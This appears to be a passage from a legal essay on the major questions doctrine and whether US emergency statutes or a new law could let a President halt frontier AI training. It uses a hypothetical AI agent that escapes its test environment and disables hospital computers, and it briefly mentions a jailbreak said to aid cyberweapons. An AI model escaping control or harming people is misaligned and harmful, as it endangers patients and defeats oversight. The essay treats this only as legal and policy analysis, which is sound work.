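Gorsuch's better argument was that Barrett relies on the Constitution whenever common sense isn't enough. If readers should be skeptical because Article I gives Congress the power to make laws, then she is protecting the same value he is, under a different name. He wrote that her approach seems to "toggle between a clear-statement rule and nothing at all."

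Barrett replied that he was attacking a "straw man", because she had never claimed that common sense alone explained the cases. She treated the Constitution as part of the context for finding a statute's most natural meaning, and thought they might differ only over how much clarity is needed. But she objected to giving up the most natural reading to keep big decisions with Congress, asking "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution lets Congress hand over a power.

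Amar and Mazzone answer that this assumes what is in dispute, because a very broad grant might be unconstitutional. They would have courts read unclear statutes narrowly to avoid deciding that question. This is reasonable when a grant is constitutionally doubtful, but it gives courts no reason to narrow a grant that Congress could plainly make.

Gorsuch argued that Kagan was inconsistent because she had read broad words generously in four earlier cases, including *Nebraska*, and was now reading equally broad words narrowly. She had also mentioned that the President's claim was unprecedented and very large, two standard considerations in the major questions doctrine. In his view, she had "all but" endorsed the doctrine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *An MQD Receipt Justice Gorsuch Overlooked* (2026) adds that Kagan and Sotomayor once joined an opinion that expressly relied on the doctrine.

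Kagan answered that, given how much he seemed to want converts, "I almost regret to inform him that I am not one." She said she had used the same method as in her dissents, and that it leads to different results under different statutes.

Gorsuch is right that the two methods overlap. Kagan asks whether Congress would likely delegate such a power, and that leaves room for a judge's own sense of how much power is too much. But she uses novelty and scale as evidence of what a statute means, and would not let them defeat a reading that the rest of the evidence supports. Her vote in the tariff case also had a firm basis in IEEPA's list of verbs.

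No theory of the major questions doctrine has the support of a majority of the justices. Gorsuch reads Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, as agreeing that the doctrine comes from the Constitution and puts a "thumb on the scale", so four justices seem to treat it as substantive. Roberts cited both the separation of powers and a practical view of what Congress intends. No other justice joined Barrett's separate opinion in either case. Notice & Comment points out that the Court has not called the doctrine a clear-statement rule, and that lower courts are confused about its status.

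### Whether the choice of theory changes results

Capozzi thinks a judge can accept the doctrine without choosing between Gorsuch and Barrett. He offers five separate defenses:

- It enforces the Constitution's rule that Congress makes the laws.
- It lets courts avoid deciding whether a broad grant is unconstitutional.
- It reflects how readers expect Congress to delegate important powers.
- It has long support in precedent.
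- It keeps too much power from building up in the presidency.

Capozzi regards any one of them as sufficient, but they are less interchangeable than that suggests, because they call for different amounts of statutory clarity. The third gives a judge no reason to reject the best reading of a statute, while the first and fifth might. The second also depends on a constitutional limit on delegating "important" matters, which the Court hasn't yet adopted, though Capozzi expects it may.

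His best reply to Kagan is that the doctrine leaves the final decision to Congress, which can still delegate a major power if it says so. In 1897 the Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railroad rates, and in 1906 Congress expressly gave it that power. But Congress took nine years to act, and in an emergency even a delay of weeks could be too long.

Capozzi also doubts that Barrett's version will often change who wins, and his essay on *Nebraska* concluded that her opinion may matter more in theory than in practice. He noted that she uses the same markers as the majority to decide whether a question is major, and then requires the agency to point to specific words or to context. Specific words sound much like a clear statement, and the context she usually relies on, the expectation that Congress decides big questions itself, counts against the agency.

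The results so far support him, since Barrett and Gorsuch voted together in both *Nebraska* and the tariff case. But in both cases Barrett also thought the government had the worse reading of the text, so neither case tested the difference. The theories lead to different results only when general wording favors the government, which is probably more common with emergency statutes than with others.

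The student loan payment pause, for example, fits the ordinary meaning of "waive", but the HEROES Act never mentions interest or monthly payments. Barrett could treat the similar relief in the CARES Act as a clue and uphold the pause. Gorsuch would have to decide whether a power to waive "any" provision is specific enough for relief costing about $100 billion, and his tariff opinion suggests he might say no.

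## Existing emergency powers tested on a frontier AI halt

A President who wanted to halt frontier AI would also have to rely on general language, because Congress wrote the laws he or she would most likely use decades before anyone trained such models. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disables computers at several hospitals, and the President then orders all US developers to stop training models larger than their current ones for six months.

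A court following *Nebraska* would probably ask first whether the statute's verb covers stopping something, and whether its object covers AI training inside the United States. It would then look at how the statute had been used before and how much was at stake.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the laws that might let the executive track and license the most capable models without help from Congress. It concludes that these laws would not be enough, though several could do part of the job. Much of this analysis also applies to a halt, which resembles a licensing system in which nobody gets a license. But the memorandum does not cover an order to stop all training, and no President has issued one, so any conclusion about a halt is partly guesswork.

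| Law | What the President may do | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | "prevent or prohibit", among other verbs | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | In a declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | "allocate" | "materials, services, and facilities" | When he thinks it will promote the national defense |
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | "require" acceptance and priority | Contracts and orders | Same |
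| Communications Act, section 706(c) | "cause the closing of" | Radio stations and some devices that emit radio waves | Mainly after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or a national emergency |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | "cause the closing of" | "any facility or station for wire communication" | After proclaiming a war or a threat of war |

### IEEPA and its foreign limits

IEEPA's verbs suit a halt well. The law lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the dealings it covers, and an order to stop training is a prohibition. The tariff ruling left this power intact.

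IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger problem. The dealings that the Supreme Court quoted from the statute include the "use" of property, and training a model uses a great many chips, but a foreign country or national must have an interest in that property. If an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas, the government would have to find that interest elsewhere, perhaps in the company's foreign shareholders or lenders, which most large companies have. If that were enough, IEEPA would let a President stop almost any big business, and a court would probably hesitate to read it that way.

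The threat must also come largely from abroad, and a model that escapes from an American company's servers is mainly a domestic problem. The President could instead cite foreign hackers who might steal the next model, or "distillation", which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has often warned that Chinese developers do this, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Both threats are foreign, but they justify restricting foreigners' access to models better than they justify stopping Americans from training them.

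Past uses of IEEPA on AI have stayed within its foreign limits. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. The rule relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government might also require safety evaluations before an American lab sells its services abroad, or before a foreign company sells a model in the United States.

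Even these measures could run into an exemption for "informational materials", which protects the exchange of things like books and films. Nobody knows whether the exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it.

IEEPA might therefore let a President cut developers off from foreign customers and investors, which could make the largest training runs harder to fund. It probably would not let him forbid the runs themselves.

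### The Defense Production Act and the power to allocate

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct industry. Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives him two main powers. He can make a company accept certain contracts and perform them before its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

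Section 101 doesn't require a declared emergency or a foreign interest, and it is broad enough to cover AI, since chips are materials, data centers are facilities, and cloud computing is a service. The term "national defense" is also broad, and the Institute for Law & AI cites official guidance that the government can use the section against cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

It is uncertain whether the statute's verbs authorize a halt. The Institute describes two ways to use these powers against dangerous models, and considers both more aggressive than any past use. The government could order developers to put other work ahead of training, or allocate scarce chips only to developers who meet its conditions.

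Priority orders would be a clumsy way to stop anything, because priority matters only when two jobs compete for the same resources. The government would have to order so much other work that no computing power was left for training, and it would presumably have to pay for that work. Companies can also normally refuse orders for services they don't perform.

Allocation is a more promising basis for a halt. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Rationing always leaves someone with less than they wanted, but it also directs scarce materials to more important uses, so withholding a material from everyone would not count as allocation.

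The government's best reply is that it can attach conditions. It could let every developer keep its chips as long as none uses them for a training run above a certain size. This may be the strongest textual argument for a halt under any of the three statutes. But it has much the same weakness as the loan plan, because the President would allocate chips to the companies that already had them and rely on the new terms to create the halt.

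Section 101 also bars the President from using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. An order that left chips idle would be hard to reconcile with a finding that the military needs more of them. The limit mentions only "material", so the government might try to avoid it by allocating data centers as "facilities".

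Past uses of the Defense Production Act offer little guidance on a halt. The federal government has used the Act on AI developers once and threatened to use it a second time, in both cases to get something from them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, required developers to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. The order relied on a different part of the Act, which lets the government collect information.

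On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted more access to Anthropic's technology, which is almost the opposite of a halt.

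Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Act clearly authorizes some compulsion, but that an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. He cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies supply products they don't normally make, it should have said so clearly. It seems reasonable to expect Congress to be equally clear before a President can order companies to stop making their usual products.

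Accounts of the allocation power's history differ slightly. The Institute wrote that nobody had used it since the Cold War ended, while Rozenshtein says both the Trump and Biden administrations used section 101's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. But neither describes a President using the section to shut down an industry.

Section 101 may not be in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A House bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

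The administration still appeared to be using the Act after the September date. On October 8 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which covers subsidies (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Five days later, *The Defense Production Act*, an essay by Grabow (2026) for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the Act as a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Both documents suggest that Congress renewed the Act, but an announcement of Title III funding does not prove that section 101 survived.

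The Act fits a voluntary halt much better. Under section 708, the President can approve agreements between companies if the agreements help the national defense, and the companies are protected from antitrust lawsuits for carrying them out. The Institute mentions agreements to pause training or to limit how fast training runs grow. Each developer might accept a pause if its rivals did too, and section 708 would let them arrange one without the usual legal risk of agreeing with competitors to hold back a product. Section 708 could not bind a company that refused to join.

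### Closing a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act, which many lawyers call Section 606, has the plainest verb of the three statutes. It lets the President "cause the closing of" certain facilities, and closing a data center would stop training there. The U.S. Code lists the section under the heading "War powers of President".

In an ordinary national emergency, subsection (c) covers radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic waves within a wide range of frequencies. Most computers emit some waves in that range, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks "device" could arguably include most servers and data centers. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951 because it was worried that an enemy could navigate by the signals. The Institute suggests that an AI system able to help with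 navigation might qualify. That reading seems strained, because Congress was concerned about the signals a device emits, not what a computer could calculate.

Subsection (d) covers any "facility or station for wire communication". Data centers send and receive data by cable, so a President could argue that they are such facilities. But training happens inside the building, so a training run on a single site might continue if the government cut only the outside cables. To stop the run, the government would have to close the whole data center, which means treating all of it as a wire communication facility, like a telephone exchange. Subsection (d) also requires at least a threat of war, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

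The Institute wrote that no President has used subsection (c). That may be wrong, because the notes in the U.S. Code list an order from December 10, 1941 on the use and control of radio stations. Roosevelt (1942) invoked subsection (d) for wire facilities the following March. Both are precedents, but they come from a world war and concern communications networks.

Nobody seems to have threatened an AI developer with section 706. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the President could make developers submit models for government review before release. They quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act because both would need stretched readings, and they found no good fit in the Defense Production Act either. A halt would need readings stretched even further, since a review only delays the release of a finished model.

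The penalties also suggest that Congress wasn't thinking of companies this large. A company that willfully disobeys an order under section 706 normally faces a fine of at most $5,000, although an individual can go to prison for a year.

### The order that switched off two models

The closest thing to a halt so far came under export control law, which does not require a declared emergency. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. Within hours it had switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

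The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this one could help people build cyberweapons and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to have a license from that moment on. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, members of Congress called this "a significant new application" of the law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global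 (2026) reports that a Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

The legal difficulty was again what the power covers. The Commerce Department may control exports, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the technology itself, because the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

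Anthropic negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, and about 100 vetted American institutions regained access to Mythos 5. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) points out that the government never published a standard for what triggered the order or what resolved it.

The June order blocked access to finished models but still let Anthropic train new ones. Commerce could interfere with training by controlling the weights, which count as technology much more clearly than a chatbot's answers do. Foreign researchers at American labs would then need a license to work with the weights. This could slow a lab down badly, but its American staff and permanent residents could keep working. Rozenshtein warns that the license requirement might also remove some of the people best able to fix safety problems.

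The order also affected OpenAI. Two weeks later, the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, though no statute says so. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument fairly well. A President might get a short halt the same way, by asking for one after showing what could happen to a company that refused.

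### How large the stakes would be

Roberts cited a cost of $469 billion to $519 billion for the loan plan. A halt has no closely comparable cost, because the government would not be giving up money it was owed. Private spending is probably the nearest substitute. The largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment, much of it for AI.

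Those totals overstate what a halt would cost. Companies use many of the same chips to run finished models for customers, and the order would still allow that. They would also postpone some spending rather than cancel it. But the $50 billion benchmark from the eviction case is low by comparison.

If roughly $500 billion a year of spending depends on new models, a six-month halt would affect $250 billion of it. Its cost would reach the benchmark if companies wasted or lost a fifth of that amount. To match the loan plan's cost, the halt would have to wipe out all of the spending for about 11 months.

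A court might skip this arithmetic and use developers' spending plans as a rough measure of a halt's economic impact, since the justices also accepted a rough measure in the eviction case. A narrower order, such as one that stopped a single company for two weeks, might stay below $50 billion. But if the President kept renewing it, a court could add the periods together.

The danger that justified the halt might raise the stakes in the court's eyes, as the government's own projections did in the tariff case, and would not lower them. A President who said that a halt was needed to prevent a catastrophe would make the best case for acting quickly, but would also concede that the question was a major one.

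Public interest in the question is another of the Court's markers, and it is present here. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of US adults said developers should pause AI development. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. A President could use these numbers to defend a halt politically, but in court they would help show that the decision belonged to Congress.

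### Bills to pause or stop AI

Roberts cited more than 80 student loan bills as a reason to rule against the Biden administration. Fewer bills deal with halting AI, but some of them more closely match the power a President would claim.

- In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on AI data centers, which they presented as a pause in AI development. The announcement is the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
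- In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).
- In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules. They described it as forthcoming in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

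A milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set rules for developers to follow before they release their most advanced models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably be the most awkward of these for the government. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a model had taken a risky action its developer did not intend. The hospital example is almost exactly such a case. If Congress had not passed the bill by then, the developers' lawyers would ask why two members had proposed giving the executive a power it supposedly already had.

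The government could fairly answer that the sponsors wanted to remove doubts about existing law and make sure that developers had a working off switch. A bill from 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant by "allocate" in 1950. But Roberts relied on the student loan bills even though they had the same weakness.

The executive's own statements would also count against its claim to such a power. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and security that called for voluntary cooperation between the government and developers. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, including their development. The disclaimer applies only to that order, and a later President could ignore it. Still, a court looking at past practice would find that a recent President had the chance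 to claim this kind of power and chose not to.

### How a halt differs from canceling debt

Unless the government tried to bring it about through priority contracts, a halt would spend no public money, so Roberts's extra caution about taxing and spending would not apply. But it would impose heavy burdens on private companies. The Defense Production Act and the Communications Act also carry criminal penalties, and the justices counted such penalties against the eviction moratorium.

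A six-month halt would be more like the eviction moratorium, a temporary restriction that the Supreme Court blocked, than the student loan payment pause, which no court struck down. The pause was also temporary, but it relieved borrowers of an obligation, while a halt would prohibit developers from doing something.

A short halt can also have lasting effects. Borrowers could resume payments where they had left off, but a developer that stopped for six months might never regain its lead over a foreign rival that kept going. According to Maldonado, American investors and executives complained that the June shutdown had given competitors time to catch up, even though it lasted less than three weeks and did not affect training.

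The Court might give the President more latitude on national security than it gave the Secretary of Education on student loans, since by Kavanaugh's count six justices would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. But all six would still have to find the power in the statute's text, and they would probably ask whether training a model in Texas counts as foreign affairs.

The President's constitutional powers are unlikely to fill the gap. In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that the President already had the power to step in before AI became a threat to national security. The obvious obstacle is the 1952 steel mills case, which President Truman lost even though the country was at war. An order stopping a private industry in peacetime without a statute looks harder to defend.

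Developers could also raise a First Amendment argument, which nobody could make in *Nebraska*. Courts have treated computer code as protected speech in some cases, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Rozenshtein considers it an open question whether a company's choices in training a model count as expression. The argument would be stronger against an order about what a model may say than against a limit on the size of training runs. The Institute for Law & AI points out that weights are purely functional, because people can't read them.

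A halted company could easily show standing, because it would have lost money. It is less certain that it would want to sue. After the June order, Anthropic negotiated, and a company called Legion Legaltech filed the lawsuit that the Harvard Law Review essay describes. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and export licenses may prefer to settle even if it could win in court. If no developer sued, other plaintiffs would have more trouble showing standing to challenge a training halt than the June order, because the models they already use would still work.

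A developer that did sue could ask within days for a temporary order blocking the halt. The early stages might go differently from *Nebraska*, where the risk of irreversible harm favored blocking the plan. The government could argue that waiting was the safe choice because a dangerous model might do irreversible harm, and the developers would reply that lost time is irreversible too. A judge who was unsure about the danger might well leave the halt in place while the case went on. The tariffs ran for about a year before the justices ruled on them, so a six-month halt could end before they decided whether it was lawful.

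## What a statute would have to say to authorize a halt

Since existing laws fit a halt so poorly, a government that wanted one would be safer with a new law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly think the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass new legislation before an agency could make developers get approval for new models. The emergency rulings give a fairly good idea of what a law authorizing a halt would need to contain.

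### The terms to spell out

The statute's verb matters most. Opponents of a halt could challenge a power to "regulate" AI training with the argument that defeated the tariffs, and a power to "modify" the rules on training with the one that defeated the loan plan. "Suspend" and "prohibit" both describe a halt, but "suspend" implies that training will resume, so a President who wanted an indefinite halt would be safer with "prohibit".

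The law must also name what the government may stop, and it can't be limited to foreign interests, as IEEPA is. It could name training runs, finished models or computing facilities, but each choice has a drawback. The AI agent in the hospital example has already finished training, so an order to suspend training would leave it running. An order to close facilities could stop it, but would also stop unrelated work in the same buildings.

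Drafters could easily forget to specify that a halt can cover every developer. In the 2021 eviction case, the justices wrote, "If a federally imposed eviction moratorium is to continue, Congress must specifically authorize it." A national halt on AI training would also be a moratorium. If a law let the President suspend "a developer's" training after an accident, a court might doubt that it let him suspend training by all developers.

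The table compares vague and clearer wording for each term. All of the wording is invented.

| Term | Vague | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "regulate" | "order a developer to suspend" |
| Object | "AI activities" | "training runs that use more than" a set amount of computing |
| Scale | "a developer" | "one or more developers, or all developers" |
| Trigger | "an AI emergency" | "a serious risk that a model will disable critical infrastructure" |
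| Duration | Nothing | "up to 90 days, unless Congress extends the period by law" |
| Who decides | "the government" | "the President, after making a written finding" |

Limits on a power, such as a cap or a time limit, can help the government defend it in court, because they make the claimed power smaller and suggest that Congress had this particular power in mind. In the tariff case, Roberts contrasted IEEPA with trade laws that contain such limits, and he expected clear language especially for what the Supreme Court opinion calls "unbounded delegations".

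### A loan pause with an end date

Congress has written terms this explicit before. Section 3513 of the CARES Act required the Secretary of Education to "suspend all payments due" on most federally held student loans until a fixed date. The text specified the action, the loans covered and the end date, but it needed no trigger because Congress had already decided that the emergency justified the pause.

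No court seems to have questioned the pause for those months. SoFi's 2023 lawsuit challenged a later extension under the HEROES Act. The major questions doctrine hardly applies to an order like section 3513, because the Secretary was carrying out Congress's instruction and did not need to claim a power.

Congress could halt AI training in the same way, by ordering it to stop until a set date. This would be the safest wording in court, but Congress would have to pass the law after the danger appeared. It would also have to act again if the danger outlasted the date, as the pandemic outlasted the CARES Act's date.

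### A surcharge with a cap and a time limit

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is closer to what a President would want, because Congress wrote it in advance and left the President to decide when to use it. It names the measure, a "temporary import surcharge" "in the form of duties", caps the surcharge at 15%, and sets a 150-day limit that only Congress can extend. The President "shall" impose the surcharge or import quotas when the conditions exist, but can refrain if he finds that restrictions would harm the national interest. If he refrains, he must tell Congress and explain his reasons to a group of its members.

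No President had used section 122 for tariffs before February 2026, as ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) notes. A lack of precedent had counted against the government in both the loan and the IEEPA cases, but it mattered much less here because section 122 expressly allows a surcharge. The courts argued instead about the conditions that trigger the power.

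The trigger is a "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficit. In *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), two of the three judges at the Court of International Trade held that the President decides whether a deficit is "large and serious", and that courts may not review his answer. But they also held that judges must decide what the technical term "balance-of-payments deficits" meant when Congress passed the law. They found that it meant a deficit on any of three measures that Congress had used in the 1970s, and that the President had relied on a different measure.

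In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2026), the Federal Circuit paused the trade court's order on June 11, writing that the government would probably win and that the narrow reading "may be incorrect". The judges did not offer their own reading, and their decision is not a precedent. Two businesses have asked the same court to uphold the trade court's decision, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

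A halt law could divide its trigger in the same way. Congress could give the President the last word on how serious a danger was by using a phrase like "if the President determines that the risk is serious". It could leave factual conditions, such as whether a model had escaped its developer's control, for courts to check. But a developer can dispute each condition. If the trigger required mass casualties, for example, an attack that disabled several hospitals without killing anyone would not meet it.

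The appeals court also saw merit in the government's argument that section 122 already has enough "guardrails" to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. This is another reason to put limits in a halt law.

Time limits can also make a court case almost irrelevant. The surcharge took effect on February 24, and the trade court ruled against it 72 days later. Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* reports that the appeals court temporarily put the ruling on hold on May 12, five days later. On the same timetable, a 90-day halt would have had only 18 days left when the first court ruled.

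The comparison isn't exact, because the Federal Circuit reasoned that refunds with interest would repay most of what importers lost by waiting, and nobody can refund a developer's lost time. So a judge might be more willing to block a halt early on, unless the danger seemed worse than the delay.

### A ban that named TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that in effect required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market. The law names both ByteDance and TikTok. Unless ByteDance sold the app, app stores and internet hosting companies could not legally "distribute, maintain, or update" it in the United States from January 19, 2025. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well under way.

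The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline. The dispute was about free speech, and the justices accepted the government's concern that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users. The Court did not have to decide whether an official had enough authority, because Congress itself had named TikTok and set the date.

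In 2020, President Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, and federal judges blocked him, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials. The 2024 law, by contrast, addressed TikTok directly.

The TikTok law is weaker support for a halt on American developers. The justices called their ruling narrow, and it depended heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the app. A halt would apply to domestic companies that no hostile government owns.

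Clear wording also doesn't guarantee enforcement. On his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days, and he renewed that instruction several times. The law allowed only one extension, but TikTok stayed available. If Congress ordered a halt that a President opposed, the President could decline to enforce it in the same way.

The TikTok law also sent legal challenges directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rather than to a trial court. A halt law could do the same, which would give developers a better chance of a final ruling before a 90-day order ran out.

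### Three invented clauses

Suppose Congress has passed an AI safety law, and after the hospital attack the President uses it to stop all large training runs in the country. The law contains one of these three clauses, all of them invented:

- **Emergency clause:** the President may "take measures necessary to address an AI emergency".
- **License clause:** the President may "waive or modify any condition of an AI license".
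- **Suspension clause:** the President may "order any developer to suspend training above a stated computing threshold for up to 90 days".

The table gives a prediction for each. "Majority" means the approach Roberts took in *Nebraska*, and Barrett has a separate column because she might accept less explicit wording.

| Clause | Majority | Barrett | Kagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Probably not enough | Not enough without other clues | Probably enough |
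| License | Not enough | Not enough | Uncertain |
| Suspension | Enough | Enough | Enough |

The emergency clause resembles the law in the eviction case, which let the CDC make rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The majority there held that those words did not cover a national ban on evictions. The government would have a somewhat better case here. The CDC's law listed small measures, which made a big one look out of place, and the emergency clause has no such list. A halt on AI training is also plainly an AI measure. But the Department of Education lost in *Nebraska* even though it was acting in its own field. The majority would probably let the President order the company to shut down the escaped agent, but not order the whole industry to stop training.

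Barrett would look for clues in the rest of the law. Suppose it also required every developer to keep a tested method of pausing its training runs, and set fines for training during a national pause. Those provisions would make little sense unless someone could order a pause, so she might well find that the President could order one.

The dissent Kagan joined in the eviction case read the CDC's power broadly, and she would probably read the emergency clause the same way. She would still expect the halt to be "necessary", so an order that also stopped small academic projects with no link to the danger could fail.

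The license clause copies the HEROES Act's verbs, "waive" and "modify", but they fit a halt even less well than they fit the loan plan. A halt restricts developers, which a waiver cannot do, so the government would have to rely on "modify". If a license let a company train models up to a certain size, cutting that size by a tenth would probably count as a modification. Cutting it to zero would abolish the license in all but name, and Roberts could again compare the change to how the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility. Barrett joined his opinion in *Nebraska* and would have no obvious reason to disagree here.

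Kagan is harder to predict. She read "waive or modify" as a single broad power in 2023, but that power let an official give relief to people an emergency had hurt. A licensing law would also normally have its own section on suspending licenses, perhaps with a right to a hearing. Just as she would not let Presidents use IEEPA to escape the limits in other trade laws, she might not let the President use "modify" to avoid the hearing. Without such a section, she would be more likely to side with the government.

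The suspension clause should satisfy all of them. It names the act, the object and the time limit, and Gorsuch's demand for specific language would be met too. But it has several gaps that developers could use:

- **The threshold.** The clause doesn't make clear whether Congress or the President states it. If the President does, he could set it low enough to cover a university lab, and a court might object to so much freedom.
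- **Renewal.** Nothing prevents a second order on day 91. The government would argue that the limit applies to each order separately, and developers would reply that it would then limit very little.
- **The trigger.** The clause has none, so the President could use it in a trade dispute or against a company he disliked.
- **Training.** A developer might split one large run into several smaller ones that each stay below the threshold, then combine the results.

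A drafter could fix each of these with one sentence. For example, Congress could forbid a second order within a year unless it passed a law approving one, and could require developers to count related runs together.

### When precise terms go out of date

One objection to the suspension clause is that AI changes quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations for most models. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing, well below a threshold that Congress had set for the original. The danger could also come from improvements made after training, which a law about training runs might not cover.

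Section 122 shows how quickly this can happen. The Court of International Trade found three measures of a deficit in the 1974 debates. One of them, the "basic balance", combined the current account with long-term investment flows. The government stopped publishing it in 1976, the year after the law took effect. The government's lawyers told the court that economists no longer consider two of the three measures relevant. The majority answered that it was "not our concern" whether anyone could still measure a deficit in those ways.

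Congress had tried to avoid this problem. An early bill defined a serious deficit by a formula covering four consecutive quarters, but Congress dropped the formula after a House committee decided that it could not define such a deficit "with mathematical exactness". Congress never stated who could choose the measure instead, so two judges used the measures of the time. Leaving a term undefined to keep it flexible is therefore risky.

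A safer statute would give someone the job of updating the term. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold as the technology develops. An American law could let an agency adjust the threshold once a year within a fixed range. The range matters because an agency that could choose any number would again have the kind of open-ended power the Court distrusts.

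The TikTok law names TikTok and also lets the President add other apps under a foreign adversary's control if their owners run services with more than a million monthly users. He must first give public notice and report to Congress. A halt law could similarly set a computing threshold and let the President add a smaller model that had failed a specified safety test.

Congress could also give the law an expiry date, as it did with the Defense Production Act. Members would then have to review the terms every few years, but the power might lapse just before someone needed it.

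None of these replies fully answers the objection, but the vague emergency clause seems worse. It would never go out of date, yet the President would probably lose in court if he used it to order a national halt. An outdated threshold might miss some dangerous models, but it would still give him firm authority over the largest training runs.

Even clear wording cannot remove constitutional objections, such as the First Amendment and due process claims that Mark and Scher expect some AI restrictions to face.

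### Why state emergency laws are a separate matter

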